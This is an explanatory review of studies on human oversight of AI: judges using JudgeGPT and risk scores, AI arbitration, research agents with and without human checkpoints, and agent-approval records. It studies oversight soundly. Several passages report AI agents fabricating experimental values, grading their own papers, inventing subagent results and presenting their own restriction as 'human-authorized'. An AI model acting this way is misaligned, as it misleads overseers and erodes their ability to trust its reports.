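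## Evidence from courts

Studies of judges in real courts avoid some of the weaknesses of laboratory experiments, because the judges can use an AI system for months and their mistakes harm people. But researchers rarely have a list of right answers, so they have to use substitutes, such as how many cases a court closes, how many people appeal, or whether a released defendant turns up for trial.

### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

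*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a field trial with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the judge's question, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

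The judges volunteered and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 of them to receive the chatbot and a course on using it in judicial work. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course. The JudgeGPT course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the chatbot's answers against the original sources.

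Training made a large difference to how much judges used the tool. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken the specific course had sent over 200 prompts each on average, while those who had taken the general course had sent fewer than 50. Homework explains some of this gap, because only the specific course set assignments that required AI. But the gap kept growing long after the three weeks of lectures, so homework can't explain all of it.

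Most judges didn't keep using the tool. The number of people who logged in at least once a month peaked at 692 in March 2025. By May 2026, it had fallen to 234 of the 1,531 registered users. Some judges may have lost interest, and others may have moved to newer commercial chatbots.

In the survey after the courses, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The specific course and the chatbot together raised that share by about 13 percentage points, so the trial compares judges who used more AI with judges who used less.

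### Training judges to ask for what they can check

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the judges' conversations by task. For the average judge, about 40% of conversations included general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. In about 17%, the judge asked the chatbot to improve text the judge had written, and in 15%, the judge asked it to write something new.

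Compared with judges who had the chatbot but took the general course, those who took the specific course used the chatbot more to improve text and summarise documents. They asked it fewer general legal questions, which the specific course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers.

This matters because some tasks are harder to check than others. A judge who asks for better grammar knows what she meant to say and can compare the new version with her own, just as she can compare a summary with the document she pasted in. But if she asks how long a party has to apply for review, she has to look up the law to check the answer, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Teaching judges which tasks to hand over may therefore protect them from errors better than just telling them to be careful, although the trial didn't compare the two.

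On average, judges asked the chatbot to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance in about 18% of their conversations. One judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Pakistan's Supreme Court had cautioned judges to verify the tool's references and preserve human oversight. The conversation records can't show whether they did, because the researchers classified only what judges asked, not how they used the answers.

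### More cases closed

District courts with a larger share of judges in the first wave of training, in March and April 2024, closed more cases that year. In the median district, about 20% of the judges were in this wave. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that training this share of judges led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Judges who had the chatbot didn't report working longer hours.

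This estimate comes from comparing changes in districts with larger and smaller shares of the 487 first-wave judges. The researchers could not directly compare judges who had the chatbot with those who didn't, because the latter took their course in 2025 and the available court records end in 2024. A district's share depended partly on how many of its volunteers were randomly drawn for the first wave and partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, which was not random. But the districts looked similar beforehand on the measures the researchers checked, which makes the comparison more credible.

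Even so, Pakistan's courts closed unusually many cases in 2024, about 4.96 million, up from 3.30 million in 2023, according to the judicial statistics that the paper reproduces. The analysis removes changes that affected all districts equally, but if the surge happened to be larger in districts with many volunteers, it would look like an effect of the chatbot. Mehmood and colleagues also did not list case counts among the main outcomes when they registered the trial.

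The size of the gain is hard to believe. If a fifth of a district's judges raised its output by 6.3% on their own, those judges must have closed about 32% more cases. Over the first forty weeks, they sent the chatbot an average of about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial reported deciding 115 cases a month. A few prompts could save a lot of time on a long judgment, but probably not enough to explain a gain that large.

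The paper's data or tables also appear to contain an error. Its summary table lists the share of first-wave judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. If only the table is wrong, the 6.3% estimate may be unaffected, but if the analysis used these values, the estimate is unreliable. The claim that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50 in judicial costs depends on the same estimate.

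### Why appeals say little about quality

A court can close more cases by deciding them badly, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. The rate fell by less than 1% at the median level of training, and this drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The result makes a large increase in obviously bad rulings unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller decline in quality.

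People appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, which is not always when the judge was wrong. A poor farmer who wrongly loses his land may give up. AI might reduce appeals without improving decisions, because a fluent ruling with many citations can persuade the loser that he has no chance. The extra cases could also have been easy ones that few people would appeal anyway.

The outcomes of the appeals would be more informative. If higher courts reversed more rulings by judges who used the chatbot, that would be evidence of harm. But Pakistani appeals can take years, and Mehmood and colleagues don't yet have data on reversals by the High Courts.

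A language model also compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the courses. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the chatbot and the specific course, against 42% for judges without the chatbot. Leaving out ties, two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 of the pairs agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

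This suggests the chatbot didn't make judges' writing worse, but the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The judges also submitted these opinions themselves as part of the course, so the sample may not represent their everyday work. A reader who sees only the opinion can assess its clarity and reasoning, but can't tell whether the judge believed the wrong witness.

The trial only tested AI as an assistant to judges. Judges decided when to consult JudgeGPT and what to ask, and no group of cases went to the chatbot alone. So the trial can't show how many of an AI system's errors a judge would catch if every case arrived with a draft ruling. It does show that a short course can change how judges use a tool, which would probably also matter to a court that introduced AI drafts.

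### Older tools that score defendants

Courts have a longer record with pretrial risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released. Most are statistical tools of an earlier kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in *Man and Machine* (2026) that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American example, adds up points for nine factors. The weights appear to come from a standard regression model and to have been rounded to make scoring easier. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, and can't read the rest of the file or draft a ruling.

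These scores are only moderately accurate. Suppose we pick one defendant who would commit a crime after release and one who wouldn't. A review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, implies that a score would rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A judge can often add to a risk score because she sees facts it leaves out, such as signs of remorse. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that her judgment may also reflect tiredness or a defendant's manner in court, which may have little to do with his risk. Whether her overrides help depends on which of these influences is stronger.

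### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA on real bail decisions. Judges chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant without any payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. A fixed formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation of one or the other. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the trial lasted two and a half years, and half of the eligible defendants had a PSA at their first hearing.

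*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The researchers could calculate a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. The figures below are derived from their counts.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
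| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond against it | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail against it | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases in which the judge chose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it slightly more often than judges who didn't, but they set cash bail about as often. They rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail they saw. So they weren't simply approving whatever the tool recommended, though some may have relied on it too much in particular cases.

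To test whether the score improved decisions, the researchers had to account for outcomes they couldn't observe. They couldn't count unnecessary cash bail orders, because nobody knows what those defendants would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it. Because the cases are assigned at random, each group has about the same unknown number of defendants, *N*, who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If judges give signature bonds to 600 of these defendants without the score and 620 with it, they set cash bail unnecessarily for *N* − 600 and *N* − 620, respectively. The score has prevented 20 unnecessary bail orders, whatever *N* is. The researchers can add the change in visible mistakes to get the total effect.

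Ben-Michael and colleagues found by this method that seeing the recommendation didn't significantly change the judges' error rate. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It offered tentative evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

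### Judges against the score alone

For human oversight, it is more relevant to compare the decisions of judges who saw the recommendation with the recommendation itself. No defendant's bail was set by the formula alone, but the researchers could still learn a lot about what would have happened if it had been. Cases where the judge and the formula agreed don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the defendant's behaviour shows which choice was right.

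The outcome is missing only when the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, which happened in less than a tenth of cases. For those cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for the formula. This produces a range that can be narrow enough to show whether the formula or the judges did better.

The formula alone tended to do worse than the judges, whether or not they saw the score. It made significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it did worse too, though that result may not hold for current models.

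Human oversight in Dane County was effective in the sense that reviewed decisions were considerably more accurate than the system's own, because judges rejected many of the formula's recommendations. But there was no sign of complementarity, since judges did about as well without the score.

However, this result doesn't prove that the judges were good at telling which recommendations were wrong. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. When most defendants would cause no trouble, a more lenient decision-maker will usually make fewer errors, even without special knowledge of each case. For example, if only 5% of defendants would commit a crime, releasing everyone would be right 95% of the time.

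The comparison also gives equal weight to an unnecessary bail order and a missed crime. A county that considers a violent crime much worse might prefer the stricter formula. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* similarly concludes that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county gives great weight to avoiding missed court dates and new crimes.

Clark-Bernhardt announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, almost a year before the early analysis appeared.

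### Do judges override the right recommendations?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

Their method relies on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges releasing many more people than others. Suppose strict judges release 60% of defendants with a certain score and lenient ones release 95%. The defendants released by lenient judges show how nearly everyone with that score behaves after release. The researchers extend the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released all of them. They can then estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants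 as a particular judge.

This requires stronger assumptions than the Dane County trial. The cases must be comparable across judges, and the pattern must also hold for the people whom even lenient judges detain. But holding the release rate fixed removes the advantage a judge gets from being more lenient, so it tests whether she picks the right people to release.

Both studies may therefore be right. Dane County's judges could have beaten a strict formula by releasing more people, even if many of their individual choices were poor. The studies also differ in their algorithms, courts and methods, so they can't show how much of the disagreement comes from leniency.

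A court could find out which judges' overrides improve decisions before deciding how much discretion to allow. Angelova and colleagues have suggestive evidence that the judges whose overrides helped made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events in a defendant's past. Perhaps courts could teach other judges to do the same. If not, they might limit when those judges can override the algorithm's score, though a defendant who is owed a human judgment could reasonably object.

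Judges elsewhere also often reject recommendations. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that the Data Collaborative for Justice found that New York City judges don't follow their assessment tool's recommendations and aren't consistent across races. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

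Judges may not resist a language model's draft rulings as readily as they resist risk scores, because a draft already contains the reasoning that a score leaves to the judge. To reject the draft, she has to write new reasons. She also has less to add if the model was given the case file.

### What judges do with sympathy and precedent

Some evidence on language models comes from mock cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

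GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The opposite was true of the judges. Law is supposed to depend on precedent, so in this case the model behaved more like a textbook judge than the judges did. Its decisions also resembled those of students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it act more like the judges, but this didn't work.

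A judge reviewing GPT-4o's drafts might therefore change some of them because she felt sorry for the defendant. Whether this would be an improvement depends on what judges are for. Someone who thinks that similar cases should have similar outcomes would count the change as a false override, because her sympathy has nothing to do with the law. Someone who thinks that judges should soften the law when it leads to an unjust result might count it as a correction. We can't calculate a reviewer's hit rate in such cases until we settle this disagreement.

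The experiment was limited to a single, unusual case, and the judges knew their answers would send nobody to prison. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since GPT-4o, and sympathy may affect their rulings differently. But the experiment shows that a human judge can change outcomes without correcting any mistake of law. A court that adds a reviewer to make AI rulings more accurate may instead get more mercy or favouritism.

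### An arbitrator who reviews an AI draft

Arbitration offers a closer example of true review. The two sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. The AI system analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final.

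Construction disputes decided on documents alone are a sensible place to start using AI. No witnesses testify in person, so the system can read the same material as the arbitrator, and usually only money is at stake. But the arbitrator's review matters more than a trial judge's might, because American courts rarely overturn an arbitration award just for errors of law or fact.

The share of drafts that arbitrators change would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether the review works. An arbitrator who changes 2% of drafts might be reviewing an excellent system or barely reading the drafts. To find out which, the association could have other arbitrators decide a sample of the same disputes without seeing the draft. Experts could then compare the AI draft, the reviewed award and the independent award without knowing which was which. If they preferred the reviewed awards to the drafts,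 the review would be improving the decisions. If they saw no difference, the parties would be paying for a review that added little.

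## Tests of AI research systems with and without human involvement

A research project is a long series of decisions, and a bad early one can make all the later work pointless. Developers have built agents that carry out the whole series, from a topic to a finished paper, so they have to decide when a person should be involved. That person can choose the question, approve the design before any experiment runs, examine the results before the agent interprets them, or check that the paper's claims match the evidence.

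Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training method makes a model more accurate. A person who reviews the research question can notice that another group has already answered it, which avoids an unnecessary project. If she reviews the design, she can notice that 30 test examples are too few. At the analysis stage, she might see that two different methods have suspiciously identical scores. If she reads only the finished paper, she can delete an unsupported conclusion, but she can't add the experiment needed to support it.

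### A few interventions or constant approval

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven modes of human involvement in the same system, which divides a research project into 23 stages. The modes range from no human input to human approval at every stage. The researchers ran each mode once on each of ten machine-learning topics, and 57 of the 70 runs produced a valid paper. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, counts papers that scored at least 5 out of 10, their threshold for acceptance.

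| Mode | Where the guidance came | Stages | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six of the stages above | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
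| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted intervention beats both full automation and constant approval. CoPilot had the best average by a wide margin, but the averages leave out runs that failed to produce a valid paper. CoPilot failed on two topics and Step-by-Step on none. If we give each missing paper the minimum score of 1, CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step shrinks from about 2.1 points to 0.8. The difference between seven accepted papers and five, out of ten topics each, could easily be luck.

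It is also unclear who judged the papers. Liu and colleagues do not name a separate judge for these scores, and in their worked example the scores come from the system's own final quality check. If that check produced all the scores, the system graded its own papers. CoPilot's guidance also covered that check, so it may have influenced the score both directly and by changing the paper.

Fabrication can also raise the system's quality scores. When the researchers switched off the part of the system that compares reported numbers with the experiment logs, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five. Three of the five contained values that did not appear in any measurement record.

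Another problem is that no person took part. A script supplied the "human" guidance and gave the same advice in every mode that covered a given stage, so Step-by-Step should have received all the advice that CoPilot did, plus approvals at the other 17 stages. Liu and colleagues suggest that those approvals added noise. Because a script doesn't get tired, the experiment couldn't test approval fatigue, the main theoretical reason for preferring a few checkpoints. Constant approval might do even worse with a real researcher clicking through 23 requests.

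The script's advice was probably also better than what many reviewers would give. One topic compared eight ways of estimating a model's accuracy from a small dataset. When the system ran without guidance, all eight methods produced a bias of exactly zero, and the system wrote the paper despite a warning. The numbers passed verification because they were real measurements, even though they couldn't be used to answer the question. In CoPilot mode, the script told the system to check that the methods gave different results. This shows that good advice is valuable, but not that a busy scientist would have thought of it.

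*AutoResearchClaw* also reports a comparison with clearer judging, in which two AI reviewers graded the experiments on 25 topics against a detailed rubric. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, and the fully automatic mode scored 0.596. Human guidance made little difference to the code but more to the analysis of results (0.523 with guidance, 0.442 without). The overall benefit is much smaller than the scores for complete papers suggest, but this comparison doesn't cover the writing, where guidance may also have helped.

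The best-supported conclusion from the seven modes is that requiring many approvals can add very little. Gate-Only covered three stages and did about as well as Step-by-Step, which covered 23. The claim that CoPilot's six well-chosen stages are far better than either is plausible but needs testing with more runs, independent judges and real people. It is also unclear whether CoPilot involved few interventions, because elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues count 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step.

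### How little two papers can prove

A month later, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo found no clear benefit from human guidance when their system, PaperClaw, managed to finish its experiments. PaperClaw, described in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, tests one hypothesis at a time and lets a user redirect it at any stage. They had Claude, an AI model, score one paper that PaperClaw wrote alone and one that it wrote with human guidance. Both scores are 7.0 out of 10 in the text, but the autonomous paper's score is 6.5 in the table, so it is unclear whether the two tied.

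A separate autonomous draft scored 3.0 after stalling at a feasibility check and producing no measured results. Ye and colleagues infer that human steering mainly helps the weakest runs. That makes sense, since a person can restart a stalled project, but they didn't give the stalled draft to a person and measure the improvement. A program that checked for results before writing a paper could also have caught this failure.

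The two papers that supposedly tied were on different topics, and one may have been easier. Scores can also vary between runs on the same topic. When Liu and colleagues ran their fully automatic mode three times per topic and kept the best paper from each set, the average score rose from 4.03 to 5.62. The two averages cover slightly different sets of completed topics, but they suggest that a paper's score can vary by more than a point by chance. Two single papers could therefore tie whether guidance helps a lot, does nothing or makes papers worse.

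Using an AI judge adds further uncertainty. Ye and colleagues' judge gave AutoResearchClaw's published example papers an average of 4.3, although that system's guided papers had averaged 7.27 in its developers' own test. The two sets of papers may have differed, but the scores from the two studies still aren't comparable. A convincing test would run the same topics several times with and without guidance, then have experts score the papers without knowing which were guided.

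### Good engineering, poor judgment

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), experts judged papers written by AI agents. The researchers gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the human teams' papers weren't public.

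Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. One of each original paper's authors helped review the result as if for the conference. Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data-detection paper 1. They criticized poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow and writing that was hard to understand.

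The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

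Both agents made their worst decisions early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A scientist who checked on the agents the first evening, instead of waiting several days for the finished papers, might have told them to run a proper test before giving up.

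The agents had asked AI reviewers for feedback, and those reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never looked for a new approach. A human reviewer who only left comments might have got the same response, so she would have needed the authority to make the agents start again.

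AI checking worked better for plain factual errors. Five times, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent caught it each time. This suggests people could leave some checking of numbers to software and spend their time judging whether the experiment answers the question.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected the design. They repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, though this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, while the earlier one left most of its budget unused. The study shows where agents failed alone, but it did not test whether guidance from a scientist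 would have rescued the papers.

### Which decisions needed correcting

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) records the corrections that experienced scientists made to the work of AI agents. Over about six months, senior researchers ran agents on 26 projects in fields including robotics, biological imaging and earth science. They reviewed the projects several times a day and redirected them when necessary. The researchers turned 248 of these corrections into test cases and sorted them into overlapping categories by the kind of judgment involved.

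| What the agent did wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Chose the wrong size or order of experiments | 123 |
| Tested something other than the project's real question | 122 |
| Overlooked a suspicious result | 88 |
| Kept to a plan that earlier results had undermined | 65 |
| Declared success or failure too soon | 47 |
| Repeated work whose answer it already had | 4 |

In one project, a small language model scored zero on three sets of programming tasks, and the agent proposed switching to a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one and asked for more suitable tasks. A later audit found that the scoring program, which would also have graded the larger model, hadn't extracted the answers from the small model's text. When the team regraded the same 480 responses, 70 were correct.

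In another project, an agent was fitting a simulation of cloth to recorded motion. It had fixed four of the six physical parameters at zero in every run, and its best results lay at the edge of the range it was searching. It proposed searching the other two parameters in finer detail, but the researcher told it to fit all six. When Sun and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 5 this case, it defended the restriction as "human-authorized", although the agent had introduced it. A model can therefore mistake a restriction noted in a project file for a human decision.

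Simple rules wouldn't replace these judgments. In one case, the right correction was to try 20 items per condition before running 200, because the set-up was untested. In another, it was to replace three short training runs with one full-length run, because short runs could only repeat a known failure. A rule such as "always start small" would have helped the first project but wasted time in the second.

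Sun and colleagues then tested whether others could recognise the better plan. Each case included the agent's original plan and the corrected one, unlabelled, along with the project's files from before the correction. Thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who were new to the projects chose the corrected plan in 182 of the 248 cases (73.4%). They could ask an AI assistant for explanations. Of five AI models tested at a medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra did best with 59.5%, and the others scored between 29% and 39%. Astra's best result at any setting was 63.5%.

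The agent's plan was the wrong one in every case, so these percentages are a kind of hit rate. They are probably higher than a reviewer would achieve at work, because somebody had already thought of the better plan and written it down. The test can't measure the false override rate, because it includes no cases in which the senior researcher wrongly changed a good plan. A reviewer who had known which plan was the agent's could have chosen correctly every time by rejecting it. The researchers were better than the models at spotting these mistakes, but they may also be more likely to interfere with good plans.

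The numbers don't measure how often agents make bad decisions. Sun and colleagues kept only cases on which the models' answers varied, which removed many that were easy for every model. They also excluded corrections they couldn't link to an error.

Every model did worse when it could read the project files. The average score was 39.2% with the files and 55.8% without them, and the latter is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The files contain useful evidence but also the original agent's explanations, which the models often accepted. Asking the models to reconsider didn't reliably help. A first reconsideration corrected 422 wrong answers but changed 302 right ones to wrong, and a second corrected 264 but changed 305 to wrong. A laboratory that uses one AI system to review another could therefore try giving the reviewer the data and code without the first system's explanations.

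### Where agents beat people

AI agents have done better than people on some research problems. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that outperformed human baselines at training a small language model quickly and at using weak models to train stronger ones. A program could score every attempt at these tasks, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever worked.

Another example comes from research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers on seven alignment failures. They cautioned that an idea is only the start of a research project, and that people might do better if they could test and revise theirs. Still, the result counts against any general claim that agents need a human partner to produce useful research.

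This result conflicts with the two rejections less than it may seem to, because the tasks were different. An agent trying to reduce a known failure has a target, and if it can measure its progress, bad ideas get bad scores. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. People are probably most useful for choosing the target and checking that the measurement means what it should. Having a person approve each attempt in between would mostly slow the search down.

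### Reading a hundred papers at once

Automated research also produces more papers than people can read. A system called FARS ran for over 417 hours from 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. A scientist who spent 40 hours a week checking them would have had about 36 minutes for each, which may be enough to spot a missing comparison but not to rerun an experiment.

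*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool for deciding which papers deserve attention. It takes papers and their automated reviews and maps them by topic, score and novelty. It also shows which criticisms tend to occur together and whether they become rarer over time. When Pal and Mueller tried it on the first 103 FARS papers, they found that weak comparisons with earlier methods, missing related work and poor statistical checks were more common among the lower-scoring papers.

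A scientist who audits the whole collection instead of approving each paper can find problems that someone reading a single paper would miss. If 40 papers lack the same statistical test, she can fix the system once rather than write 40 comments.

The tool's usefulness depends on the quality of its scores and reviews. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6 out of 10, so the scores barely separate them. Automated reviewers can also be too generous. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one recommended accepting early drafts from projects that the experts later rejected, and the agents cited its praise in their final reports. A paper with a serious error that the AI reviewer missed would not stand out on the map. Pal and Mueller say that their tool doesn't validate scientific claims or replace expert review. Anyone using it should also read some randomly chosen papers, for the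 same reason that benefits offices should check some unflagged cases.

### Partners in more than name

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI systems already work as "co-scientists" but lack what they need to do natural science alone. The systems learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much practical knowledge, such as which recipes work only with undocumented changes. Training on human preferences also pushes a system's ideas towards consensus. The paper reports an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers produced similar hypotheses in two scientific fields. A scientist who has watched a recipe fail, or who holds an unpopular theory, can add something that a second model probably can't.

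They consider these weaknesses inherent in how developers build current systems, which may be too strong. They cite a 2025 study in which language models repeatedly missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. But on Sun and colleagues' cases about suspicious results, GPT-6 Astra chose the corrected plan 72.2% of the time, close to the researchers' overall score. It scored only about 55% on cases where the agent had drifted from the real question, so the need for a human partner may be shrinking faster in some parts of research than in others.

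The argument is strongest for laboratory work, where an agent can't learn from thousands of quick failures because one attempt to make a new material can take months and produce a result that somebody still has to interpret. In 2025, an AI system proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, but Bisht and colleagues point out that people had specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success. This single success doesn't show how the system or the people would have done alone. The tests described above offer little evidence about laboratory work, because Sun and colleagues excluded wet-laboratory work and AutoResearchClaw's biology tasks used computer models of cells.

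A sceptic could reply that such a partnership may exist in name only. Bisht and colleagues call a system a co-scientist as long as people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, running the experiments or interpreting the results. A system would meet this definition if a technician mixed whatever it specified. The technician would be in the loop, because the experiment could not proceed without her, but she might not know its purpose or have any right to refuse it.

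Even the choice of research problem can be less of a human decision than it looks. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. The analysis doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing, but a scientist who considers only the questions her tools handle well has let the tools limit her choice.

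Sun and colleagues' senior researchers were fuller partners because they followed the projects closely, had the authority to change the plan and left a record of when they did. This took several reviews a day, whereas the purpose of running agents on many projects at once is to need fewer reviews. A laboratory that doubled its projects without adding scientists could list the same people on its papers even though each project got half as much of their attention.

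## Usage records and surveys of deployed AI

Companies that provide AI agents can record how often users approve, interrupt or correct them. These records cover far more people than any experiment, and they come from ordinary work. But they don't show whether a user read a request before clicking "approve", and they rarely show whether the agent was about to make a mistake. They are therefore much better evidence of how often people intervene than of how many errors people catch.

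### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude. Its evidence on experienced users comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

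Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions behind them stopped Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that would make people approve every action.

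A less flattering interpretation is that many experienced users have largely stopped reviewing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners, and they don't interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns. They may also give it longer tasks. If a beginner's turn had 5 actions and an experienced user's had 20, the beginner would interrupt once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 222. Beginners can also stop a bad action by refusing permission, so experienced users may intervene less in total.

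Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Claude classified users' reasons and attributed 32% of interruptions to missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

The heaviest users may also have trusted the agent more than other users did from the start. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

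Both interpretations are probably true of some users. To find out which is more common, Anthropic would need to know which turns contained serious mistakes. Experienced users' higher interruption rate would show good monitoring if they interrupted those turns much more often than other turns, but not if they interrupted both equally often.

The study also estimates how often people take part when other companies' agents use Claude. It counts tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching software for unknown security flaws. When Anthropic checked these classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore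 treats the percentages as upper bounds. However, Anthropic can't see whether a customer has someone review the agent's work later.

Less human involvement in complex tasks would matter most if those tasks included many irreversible actions. Claude classified only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. If that estimate is accurate and software could recognise such calls in advance, companies could require approval for those calls alone.

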